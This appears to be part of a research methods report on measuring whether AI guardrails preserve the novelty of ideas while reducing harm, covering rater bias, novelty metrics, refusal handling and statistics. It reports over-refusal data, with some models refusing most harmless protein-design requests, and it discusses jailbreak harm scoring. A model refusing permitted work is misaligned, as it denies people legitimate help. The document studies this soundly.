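This result warrants caution. Francesca Gino collected the study's data, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors record who handled the data in their joint papers. Scott Wiltermuth reports there that he never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation into her work, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). She denies academic misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). None of this shows that the cashier result is wrong. The paper reports leniency towards creative wrongdoing across six studies, and Wiltermuth and Lynne Vincent collected the data for four of them.

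The leniency appeared mainly when the wrongdoing did little harm, so it could be a particular problem for experiments that use pranks. This finding is only indirect evidence about harm ratings, though, because the students judged how unethical the theft was, not how much damage it did. Answers to a clearly anchored question about severity may be less affected by this leniency.

If both biases affect the raters, they could make a guardrail look worse than it is. Raters would see ideas that were no longer violent as less novel, so the guardrail would appear to reduce novelty more than it did. They would also rate ideas that became more ordinary more harshly for harm, because those ideas would no longer benefit from the halo effect. This would hide some of the reduction in harm.

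In both Graz studies, the same kind of panel rated harm and originality, and in the original study the same four people rated both. Participants' average harm and originality scores correlated at 0.62 in the original study and 0.68 in the true-crime study. In the original study, originality on the revenge stories had almost no correlation with originality on an ordinary creativity test (0.11). That could mean the originality ratings partly measured harm. However, the ordinary test measured originality with only one subtest and didn't emphasise it in the instructions, so a weak correlation isn't surprising. Ideas for extreme revenge may also be rarer than ideas involving gossip, and therefore more original.

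Segatta and colleagues provide some evidence that the raters don't entirely account for the relationship. In their revenge tasks, harm and originality were correlated only among people with medium or high moral disengagement, a tendency to excuse harmful behaviour. The raters saw answers without identifying codes, so a simple halo effect should have appeared for everyone. But people who don't excuse harm may have had few very harmful ideas, which would also weaken the correlation.

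Separate panels for harm and novelty are still worth using, because they prevent a rater who has just given an idea the top score for harm from letting that impression affect its novelty score. Some bias remains, since the novelty panel still reads about the violence and the harm panel still notices the cleverness. Researchers can measure this bias by adding test pairs to the list, such as two thefts of the same amount, one ordinary and one ingenious. If the harm panel consistently gives the ingenious theft a lower severity score, the difference shows roughly how large the bias is.

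### Lay raters, experts and model judges

Ordinary people are well suited to judging how upsetting a prank would be, because they could be its targets. But their judgments may differ systematically. In *Exploring Evaluations of Aggression Within Malevolent Creativity*, Japp (2025) notes that there is little research on such judgments. She grouped raters by their personality traits and found that these profiles influenced how they rated both the harm and the originality of aggressive ideas. A panel of five friends from the same laboratory may therefore agree closely without representing anyone else. Recruiting a varied panel will probably lower the ICC, but the average rating will represent a wider range of people.

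Domain experts can judge things that lay raters can't, especially feasibility. A police officer may know that a trick which sounds ingenious is common and rarely works. Experts are expensive and scarce, which usually means fewer raters per idea, and they are more necessary for scoring whole plans than one-sentence pranks. Experts can also disagree. Li and colleagues, for example, agreed only moderately about moralizing in their own writing sessions with Gemini.

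A language model can also act as the judge, as a separate program did in the experiment by Chacón Menke and Tan. It can rate thousands of ideas cheaply, which is useful in experiments without human participants. The studies in the table above used human raters, whose high agreement isn't evidence that a model would do as well on revenge ideas.

A model judge may have guardrails of its own. It might refuse to rate the worst ideas, or give a high harm score to anything that mentions a weapon. It might also be influenced by a polite warning that a human rater would ignore. If it comes from the same family as one of the models in the experiment, it may favour that model's style. Asking it to rate each idea five times isn't the same as using five raters, because the runs share the same biases and the Spearman-Brown formula assumes independent errors.

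Researchers who use a model judge should have people rate a random sample of ideas from every group, then compare the judge's scores with the human ratings within each group. Scoring every idea 0.3 points too harshly barely affects the comparison between groups. But if the judge is 0.3 points too lenient only on the constrained model's ideas, the guardrails will appear to reduce harm even if they have no effect, and the judge's overall correlation with human ratings might still be high.

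Percentage agreement can be especially misleading when harmful ideas are rare. If people consider 10 of 100 ideas harmful, a judge that labels every idea harmless reaches 90 percent agreement with them but misses all 10 harmful ones. The researchers should report how many harmful ideas the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

### The effect of the material on raters

Rating harmful ideas can be unpleasant work. Participants in the original Graz study produced more than 1,700 of them, all from everyday grievances, and an unconstrained model could produce much worse ones. Raters should know what they will be reading before they agree, and they should be able to skip an idea or stop without losing pay. Short sessions and someone to talk to also help.

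A model judge can screen the ideas first, so that only a few willing and well-supported raters see the most extreme ones. Alternatively, researchers can recruit a larger panel and give each person a random share of the ideas. With 20 raters and five ratings per idea, each person reads a quarter of the ideas.

Limiting exposure may improve the data as well. A rater who has read several hundred acts of revenge may start to find the milder ones harmless, which would lower their severity scores as the session goes on. Researchers can check for this by repeating a few early ideas near the end and comparing each idea's two scores.

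## Measuring whether novelty is preserved

Researchers can't say how novel an idea is until they decide what to compare it with. They might compare it with the other ideas in the study, with what the rater already knows, or with everything already public.

Whether an idea counts as novel can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose someone suggests that a bakery sell bread by subscription. If nobody else in the study suggests this, it is novel compared with the other ideas. But a rater who already gets bread by subscription will find it ordinary, and a web search may turn up dozens of bakeries that offer it. A baker who wants to stand out from competitors needs to compare the idea with what is already public. A guardrail test can use any of these comparisons, as long as the reference set is the same for the models with and without the guardrail.

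### Human ratings

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to rate how novel ideas for student products were "relative to other products you have seen". Of these ideas, 200 came from a 2021 MBA course and 200 from GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the students' ideas averaged 40.6. GPT-4's averaged 36.7 with a plain prompt and 36.1 with a prompt that included examples of good ideas.

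Such ratings miss copying from obscure sources. If a guardrail made a model copy little-known products, the raters might not notice. A search of catalogues or patents could catch this, but it takes much more work per idea.

Psychologists often train a few raters instead. These raters usually give each idea a single score from 1 to 5 for how uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking and clever it is, according to *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026). A guardrail could affect these qualities differently, and a single score would hide the difference. For example, a guardrail that removed cutting jokes might make ideas less clever but no more common.

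In the data that Domanti and colleagues analysed, the two trained raters agreed well but gave 94 percent of the ideas a score of 2. With 4,813 ideas, the researchers could still detect small differences between groups. An experiment with a few hundred ideas might find no loss of novelty simply because the raters used so little of the scale.

In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, experts in the relevant field judge how creative products are compared with one another, using their own sense of what is creative instead of a set definition. This suits stories and designs, for which written criteria are hard to agree on. But the experts judge creativity as a whole, not novelty specifically. Their judgments are also relative to the products in that study, so they have to judge ideas from both models together.

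Bouter and Saunders, in *When AI Says No*, applied the technique to two versions of an assistant based on Llama 3.1, one that gave dissenting feedback and one that agreed with the user. Each of the 22 participants wrote three endings to a story, received feedback and wrote three more. Three experts then ranked the final endings by creativity. On average, they ranked the dissenting group's endings higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, even with a one-sided test for that advantage (p = 0.111).

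Two of the experts agreed moderately with each other and only weakly with the third. They also said that technical quality had some influence on their rankings, though not a strong one. A guardrail that polished the writing could therefore raise its creativity ranking slightly without changing the ideas.

### Rarity within the sample

Another approach is to count how often each idea occurs in a reference sample. An idea that makes up a fraction f of the ideas in the sample has a rarity of 1 - f. *Automatic Creativity Measurement in Scratch Programs Across Modalities* (2022) traces this definition to the Torrance test, a widely used creativity test that takes its frequencies from a sample of the general population.

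A guardrail can easily distort the result if researchers calculate the frequency of ideas separately for each group. Suppose each model helps people produce 100 pranks. Hiding the rival team's mascot comes up 20 times with the unconstrained model and once with the constrained one. Within each group, the prank's rarity is 0.80 for the unconstrained model and 0.99 for the constrained one, so the guardrail seems to have made the same prank more novel. If the researchers pool all 200 ideas, its rarity is 0.895 in both groups. A reference sample from people working without AI is better still, because the guardrail can't affect it.

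Someone also has to decide which ideas count as the same. Hiding the mascot and borrowing it for a day could be one idea or two. If the constrained model tends to give vague suggestions, such as "do something unexpected with the mascot", they may not fit any existing category and so may look rare. Rarity also can't distinguish a brilliant suggestion from a meaningless one if neither has occurred before, because both get the maximum score.

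### Semantic distance

Semantic distance avoids sorting ideas into categories. A program first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings have arrows pointing in similar directions. If θ is the angle between two arrows, then:

semantic distance = 1 - cos θ

In tests of unusual uses, researchers treat the distance between an object and its suggested use as a measure of originality. Domanti and colleagues give the example of a shovel and the suggestion to use it to fling tennis balls for a dog. The angle between their vectors is 68 degrees and its cosine is 0.37, so the distance is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

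The match with human originality ratings is fairly poor, with Domanti and colleagues citing a correlation of 0.20. One reason may be that nonsense can score as very distant. "Use the shovel to forgive a Tuesday" has little to do with shovels, but it is useless as a suggestion. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups of metaphors. Language models imitating a variety of people produced less diverse metaphors than any of the human groups, and the paper concludes that the diversity they did achieve reduced coherence.

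Safety wording causes a different problem, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let u and v be the embeddings of two unrelated ideas, and w the embedding of a standard reminder to be respectful. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The distance between the ideas is then 1 - 0 = 1. Suppose that adding the reminder to both texts simply adds w to both embeddings. Then:

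cos θ = (u + w) · (v + w) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

The distance between the texts falls from 1 to 0.5, although the ideas haven't changed.

The same reminder can also make each idea look more novel. If the cosine between the first idea and the task is 0.6, their distance is 0.40. The reminder has nothing to do with the task, so adding it reduces the cosine to 0.6 / √2, or 0.42, and increases the distance to 0.58. Real embeddings don't add up this neatly, but the direction of both errors is plausible. A researcher who forgot to remove the reminders might wrongly report that the guardrail made ideas more novel and more alike.

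Removing stock phrases helps, but a guardrail can also change the style of the whole answer. Terwiesch and colleagues had a language model rewrite all 400 product ideas, then compared how similar the ideas were before and after. If a difference between two groups disappears once all the ideas are rewritten in the same style, it probably came from the wording. The rewriting model also needs checking, because one with strong guardrails might soften the harmful ideas.

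### Scores from a trained model

Researchers can also train a language model on human originality ratings and use it to score new ideas. OCSAI, which scores unusual uses of objects, learned from 27,217 rated answers. Its correlation with human ratings has reached 0.81, much higher than semantic distance achieves.

Domanti and colleagues tested whether such scorers treat people's and models' ideas equally. They collected ideas for using a shoe and a fork from 81 psychology students and from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the students into a more creative half and a less creative half. They then cut every answer to its core idea and scored it again. For instance, an answer describing how to turn a shoe into a small Zen garden with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake would become "portable Zen garden". The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

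| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | Less creative students | More creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, full answers | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 |

On full answers, both automated scorers rated ChatGPT-4o's ideas above those of the more creative students, while the human raters preferred the students' ideas. Much of ChatGPT-4o's advantage came from extra detail. Its average rating of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points when the answers were reduced to their core ideas.

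The comparison with the more creative students needs care because Domanti and colleagues divided the students separately for each scorer, using that scorer's ratings. They also cite Arora and colleagues (2025), who found that OCSAI still scored machine ideas higher than students' ideas after similar cuts. The two results are closer than they seem, because OCSAI's average core score for both halves of the students combined would be lower than ChatGPT-4o's 2.77.

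Guardrails may change how much a model writes, which can distort automated originality scores. If the constrained model leaves out details, its ideas may score lower even though people wouldn't notice a loss of originality. Explaining every suggestion at length may raise the scores. A scorer trained on unusual uses for forks may also do badly on revenge ideas, so it needs the same check against human ratings as a model that judges harm.

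General-purpose judges can also give scores so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish between models. *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rate six models' answers from 1 to 5. When the models described the consequences of imaginary events, every model averaged at least 4.85 for elaboration, the amount of detail, but between 3.58 and 4.11 for originality. If originality scores were also close to the maximum, a more original model would have almost no room to score higher, and a guardrail that reduced originality could seem harmless.

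### Novelty and set diversity

All these measures can score a single idea, but set diversity can only be scored for a group of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate set diversity with an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop stand and a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack. The first two are similar because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap is very different from both.

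Researchers usually measure the diversity of a set of ideas by the average semantic distance between two ideas, taken over every pair in the set. A set of n ideas has n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas have 4,950.

Ideas can become more novel while the set of ideas becomes less diverse. In this invented example, two models each suggest three ways to advertise a bakery, and people rate the novelty of the suggestions from 1 to 5.

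| | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | Loyalty card (2) | Bread-scented bus stop (4) |
| Second idea | Free samples at the station (2) | Bread-scented poster (4) |
| Third idea | Baking lessons for children (3) | Bread-scented leaflet (4) |
| Mean novelty | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Distances between the pairs | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.70 | 0.20 |

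The constrained model is better for a baker who wants one unusual suggestion, but it gives little more than one idea to a baker who wants several different options. If every bakery in town uses the same model, the scented bus stops will soon no longer be unusual.

The choice of reference set can produce a similar split in the results. *IDEAFix* (2026) used prompts and other strategies to make models' ideas more novel, then measured novelty again, using the ideas from all the models as the reference set. Individual ideas had become more novel and rarer, but the models' ideas as a whole were still very similar to one another.

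### Two experiments with different results

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found such a split in an experiment where 293 people in Britain each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. One group wrote alone. Another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Then 600 other people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI.

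Readers rated how novel, original and rare each story was, and Doshi and Hauser averaged the answers into a novelty score. The usefulness score combined how appropriate the story was for its audience, whether it could become a book and whether a publisher was likely to develop it. They measured similarity as the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. The table shows the changes compared with people writing alone.

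| Measure | One AI idea available | Up to five available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increase in similarity is small on a 100-point scale. Doshi and Hauser describe it as 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range among people writing alone, but that range was only 8.1 points, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for novelty. Stories by writers who were given GPT-4's suggestions were also about 5 percent more similar to those suggestions than stories by people writing alone, which suggests that the writers stayed fairly close to them.

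*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern. In the experiment, 844 volunteers gave 3,414 responses, each a creative use for a common object such as a tyre. Before answering, they ranked examples by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were six ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, some or many of the examples came from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label. Each answer became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

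Answers were more diverse after people saw many AI examples. The effect, measured by Cliff's delta, was 0.31 when the examples were labelled and 0.26 when they were not, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. With fewer AI examples, only the unlabelled condition differed from the control, with a smaller effect of 0.11. AI did not detectably affect the originality of individual ideas (p = 0.97), but a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings scored originality, so this result depends on how accurate those scores were.

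The control groups may explain much of the disagreement between the two experiments. Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote alone, so each person started from a different place. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' control condition, people saw one another's ideas, and their answers became more alike as the chain went on. With many ChatGPT examples in the chain, the estimated trend in diversity was instead close to level or slightly upward. People in that experiment also read the AI examples without talking to the model, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for ideas to use in their own work.

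In a guardrail experiment, people in both groups should therefore either work alone or see one another's ideas.

### Later studies and meta-analyses

Most later evidence supports Doshi and Hauser's finding about diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three other studies alongside their own and found that AI ideas were consistently less diverse than human ones, with effects ranging from small to very large. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison by Moon and colleagues (2025) of 2,200 college admissions essays. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

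Two meta-analyses of people working with AI give rather different estimates. *Generative AI and Creativity* found that AI help increased creativity by 0.27 standard deviations but reduced diversity by 0.86. The diversity estimate combines only six comparisons from four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's. Without the most extreme comparison, the reduction was 0.66.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, analysed a larger set of 61 effects from 19 studies. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts at 0.33 standard deviations. The effect was stronger when the task limited the range of relevant ideas than in very open tasks. Revenge tasks may therefore be more prone to this effect, because a story about a particular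 neighbour's broken promise leaves fewer options than listing unusual uses for a brick.

The evidence on originality is weaker. In *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies comparing human and AI ideas, Biskjaer and de Rooij found that AI's apparent advantage in originality came from just a few studies.

These analyses compare AI with no AI or with human ideas, so they don't estimate the effect of a guardrail. Both models in a guardrail experiment might make people's ideas more alike by the same amount. The loss of diversity from post-training described earlier is a reason to check whether the guardrail also reduces diversity, but the experiment has to measure by how much.

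### Number and length of ideas

A guardrail often changes how many ideas people get, which can raise or lower novelty scores. The Torrance method adds up the rarity of all a person's ideas. Ten ideas with a rarity of 0.8 each total 8.0, while six rarer ideas at 0.9 each total only 5.4. A model that refused some requests could therefore seem less original merely because it produced fewer ideas.

Dividing by the number of ideas can cause the opposite error. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022) measures flexibility, or the variety of a person's ideas, as the number of categories divided by the number of ideas. Five uses for a fork that fall into two categories score 0.4. If the person adds five more uses and one of them starts a third category, the score drops to 0.3, although the list now has more variety.

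The number of ideas can differ widely between groups. In the study by Domanti and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 43.8 ideas per session, compared with 15.6 from each student. Asking for a fixed number of ideas removes most of this difference. Otherwise, researchers can draw random samples of the same size from both groups and report the number of ideas separately. Keeping only the first few ideas from each source could bias the comparison if the constrained model tends to start with its safest suggestions.

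Length affects all the automated measures, and possibly human ratings too. Doshi and Hauser required exactly eight sentences, and Ashkinaze and colleagues told ChatGPT to match the length of human answers. *The creative psychometric item generator* (2024) instead checked afterwards whether length correlated with originality scores. For most models the correlation was between −0.3 and 0.3, so length probably did not fully explain the higher scores.

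Adjusting for length can also hide a real loss of novelty. If a guardrail removes the inventive details from stories, that makes them both shorter and less original. Researchers should therefore report the result for full answers as well as the adjusted one.

### Why usefulness needs its own rating

A model can increase novelty by suggesting things that nobody would want, such as a bakery with no bread. Raters should therefore score usefulness separately, using a definition that suits the task, for example whether a story is publishable or whether students would buy a product.

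In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's product ideas were slightly less novel than students' ideas, but people were more willing to buy them. Purchase intent averaged 40.4 percent for the students' ideas and 46.4 or 49.3 percent for GPT-4's, depending on the prompt. Someone who looked only at novelty would have chosen the students' ideas, even though people wanted those products less. Across all the ideas, novelty and purchase intent had almost no correlation (-0.08), so neither measure could replace the other.

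A guardrail might also preserve novelty but reduce usefulness. If it made a model avoid brand names, prices and practical instructions, the suggestions could be as unusual as before but harder to act on.

### Choosing measures and reporting them

The best measure depends on who will use the result.

| What someone wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Will a person who asks for one suggestion get a more ordinary one? | Human ratings of novelty and usefulness on a harmless task |
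| Will many users end up with similar ideas? | Average distance between ideas from different users, plus a manual check of a sample |
| Will a team that keeps only its best idea do worse? | Novelty and usefulness of the top-rated ideas, and the number of ideas |
| Is a suggestion new to the world? | A search of products, patents or other public records |
| Would the remaining harmful ideas surprise those who have to prevent them? | Novelty ratings of the harmful ideas by experts in prevention |

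Answering the second question requires ideas from different users, because a model may give one person ten varied suggestions and give everyone else the same ten.

If automated scores and human ratings of the same ideas lead to different conclusions about the guardrail, the human ratings better indicate what users would notice.

Researchers also need to report the novelty of harmful and harmless ideas separately. Suppose that in a hypothetical experiment on revenge, 60 of 100 ideas from the unconstrained group are harmful. The harmful ideas have a mean novelty of 3.6 and the harmless ones 2.6, so the overall mean is 3.2. With the constrained model, only 20 of 100 ideas are harmful, but the mean for each kind stays the same. The overall mean still drops by 0.4 points, to 2.8, because the guardrail replaced harmful ideas with harmless ones, which were less novel in both groups.

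Even the separate figure for harmful ideas can mislead. If the guardrail mostly blocks familiar pranks, the few harmful ideas that get through will be more novel on average, even though the model hasn't invented anything new. Researchers should also report how many highly novel harmful ideas each group produced, and they still need to compare the groups on a matched harmless task.

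## Refusals, and the statistics of a two-part claim

A refusal contains no idea, so raters cannot score its novelty. Researchers must still decide how to handle refusals in the analysis, and their decision can determine whether a guardrail seems to preserve novelty.

Suppose researchers send an unconstrained model 100 requests, each for one revenge idea, and it answers them all. Sixty of the ideas are mild and average 2.8 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 5. The other 40 are severe and average 3.3, so the overall mean is 3.0. The researchers then add a guardrail that refuses exactly the 40 requests that led to severe ideas and leaves the other 60 answers unchanged.

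| Treatment of the 40 refusals | Unconstrained mean | Constrained mean | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.0 | 2.8 | -0.2 |
| Score each one as 1 | 3.0 | 2.08 | -0.92 |
| Compare only the requests that both models answered | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

Two of the three methods show a loss of novelty even though the guardrail didn't change any of the ideas. Leaving out the refusals lowers the mean only because the severe ideas were more novel than the mild ones. If they had been less novel, the same guardrail would have seemed to make the model more original. Scoring a refusal as 1 wrongly treats it as an extremely ordinary idea.

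Harm is easier to score, because a refusal gives the user nothing harmful and a zero makes sense. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a scoring method that works this way. A judge decides whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula as:

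harm = (1 - refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Novelty has no such natural zero.

How refusals are counted can matter just as much in real tests. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 models predict what a piece of software will do next. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 of the 1,632 items, nearly all because of Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks. It scored 26.35 percent with refusals counted as failures and 44.93 percent with them excluded. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra, refused nothing and scored 49.57 percent. Saban and colleagues count refusals as failures because a simulator that doesn't answer is useless. They warn against comparing Claude's higher score with other models' scores, since it depends on which items Claude answered.

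Those items can be quite different from the full set. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 71 of 100 stand-ins for toxins but only 18 of 100 harmless sequences. About three quarters of the sequences it did screen were therefore harmless, compared with half of the full set.

Putting the refusals back doesn't always help either. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied bias in three small models, of which only Llama 3.1 refused anything. On one set of prompts, it refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. By a measure based on biased words, its answers were 2.16 times as biased about North Koreans as about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains no biased words. With another word list, including the refusals widened the gap, but only because the list contained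 "can", which the program found in "I can't". An automated originality scorer could give refusals equally meaningless scores.

### Which novelty to compare

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate separately from the answers' scores. That suits a guardrail experiment too, but researchers still have to choose which answers to compare.

| Quantity | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Novelty of everything each model answered | To describe the ideas that users of each model see |
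| Novelty on requests that both models answered | To find out whether the guardrail makes the remaining ideas more ordinary |
| Share of all requests that produce a highly novel idea | To measure what users get overall, including refusals |
| Novelty and refusal rate on matched harmless requests | To choose a guardrail for a brainstorming tool |

Measuring the share of all requests that produce a highly novel idea avoids having to invent a novelty score for refusals. Suppose 12 of the 60 mild ideas and 16 of the 40 severe ones score at least 4 for novelty. If the guardrail refuses the requests that produced the severe ideas, that share falls from 28 to 12 percent. The drop is mostly a benefit when the requests are for revenge, but it would be a serious loss if they were for bakery names.

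Medical statisticians have a similar problem, called truncation by death. A trial may measure patients' quality of life after a year, but those who have died don't have one. *Causal Inference* (2017) points out that treating these values as ordinary missing data assumes that they exist. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) explains that comparing the survivors in each group doesn't give a causal effect, because the treatment may have changed who survived. It adds that a combined score for survival and quality of life does give a causal effect, but mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on quality of life. Statisticians therefore often estimate the effect among patients who would survive with either treatment.

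The equivalent for a guardrail is the effect on requests that both models would answer:

effect = E[Y(constrained) - Y(unconstrained) | both models answer]

Here Y is an idea's novelty and E is the average. In an experiment without people, researchers can send every request to both models and record which requests both answer. They should repeat this several times and with several wordings, because refusals can depend on small details. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of one set of questions when the questions presented a gamble before a safe option, and 1 percent when the safe option came first.

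In an experiment with people, each person uses only one model, so nobody can observe whether the other model would have refused them. But people can still come up with an idea after a refusal. If the experiment measures the ideas people finally submit, those ideas have novelty scores and belong in the analysis. Excluding everyone who received a refusal would remove the people who made the most harmful requests, mostly from the constrained group. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as judges, addresses a similar problem. Rewording a question can change whether the judge answers, so analysing only the answered questions can bias the comparison, and the paper therefore also reports worst-case bounds.

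Such bounds are easy to calculate for novelty. If the constrained model refuses 10 of 100 harmless requests and its other 90 ideas average 3.4, the mean for all 100 would have been between 3.16, if the missing ideas had all scored 1, and 3.56, if they had all scored 5. Even a 10 percent refusal rate leaves a range of 0.4 points, too wide to rule out a loss of, say, 0.2.

### Hedged compliance

In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot audit, 57 percent of responses were full refusals and 15 percent were hedged compliance, in which the model gave a warning or refusal but then helped. Counting hedged compliance as refusal would have raised the apparent refusal rate to 72 percent.

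The harm score should depend on what the response supplies. According to the version of the StrongREJECT instructions in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), disclaimers shouldn't normally affect the score, and a response with no specific help counts as a refusal. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* also has the judge record whether the model explicitly refuses. A judge who takes that literally might record a refusal when a response begins with "I can't help with that" and then gives a detailed plan. The formula would then give the plan a harm score of 0 instead of close to 1. Researchers should check a sample of such responses by hand.

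A response that supplies everything after a warning also differs from one that leaves out the most harmful part. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. A partially compliant response addresses the task but leaves out something substantial, with an explicit caveat. It gives less help, so counting it together with full answers that carry a warning would hide some of a guardrail's effect.

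Across the paper's 19 models, 15.8 percent of responses complied partially. The refusal rate was 30.2 percent under a strict definition and 47.3 percent when partial and non-responsive answers were included. The paper defines strict refusal inconsistently. The methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while the results section counts direct and indirect refusals. The difference hardly matters here because non-responsive answers and indirect refusals were both rare, but it could matter for a model that often changes the subject.

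Simple programs for finding refusals can also make mistakes. One of the programs used by Kashif and colleagues originally missed 20 refusals because "can't" was written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. With that error, the measured refusal rate for North Koreans on that set of prompts would have been 1.15 times the rate for Americans, compared with 1.76 times after the correction.

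### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set used the same task with an ordinary human protein, a protein from a hazardous organism, and a dual-use protein. Dual-use proteins, such as toxins, have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In May 2026, they sent every request five times to each of 19 models. The table shows the refusal rates for six of those models.

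| Model | Harmless version | Dual-use version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |

Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use requests minus the rate for harmless ones, measures how well a model separates the two. Kimi refused the most requests but hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which already refused every dual-use request.

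These rates are probably a poor guide to ordinary brainstorming, because few guardrails respond to a request for bakery names as they do to one about protein design. The dual-use requests also describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. And the models are commercial products, some with separate filters, so the table compares whole services rather than single guardrails.

Any claim that a guardrail preserves novelty has to account for over-refusal. If a constrained model refuses one in five harmless requests and answers the rest as inventively as before, the novelty of its answers is unchanged, but many users get no ideas. Researchers could therefore set a limit on extra refusals of harmless requests, such as two percentage points, as well as on lost novelty.

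### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A nonsignificant difference in novelty between the two groups on an ordinary significance test doesn't show that the guardrails preserved novelty, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a large loss.

Suppose each group has 60 people, about as many as in NCITE's prank experiment, and each person submits one idea. If novelty scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(2/60), or 0.164. If the constrained group's ideas average 0.30 points lower, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from -0.62 to +0.02. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes losses of more than half a point.

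*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns against treating an interval that includes zero as evidence that two methods are alike. People often make similar claims about AI models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performed as well as the original. No one making these claims had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Singh concludes that the evidence for the claims is insufficient, not that they are false.

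The solution is to decide in advance the largest loss of novelty that would still count as preserving it, called the non-inferiority margin. Medical researchers use such a margin when they expect, for example, a simpler operation to work about as well as the standard one. While an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference, a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, and the data have to rule this out. A small, noisy experiment will therefore usually fail the test.

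The invented results below use a margin of 0.2 points. Novelty counts as preserved only if the lower end of a 90 percent interval is above -0.2, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Change in novelty | 90 percent interval | Significant at 5 percent (two-sided)? | Novelty preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.05 | -0.15 to +0.05 | No | Yes |
| -0.05 | -0.45 to +0.35 | No | Not shown |
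| -0.10 | -0.18 to -0.02 | Yes | Yes, with a small loss |
| -0.40 | -0.55 to -0.25 | Yes | No |

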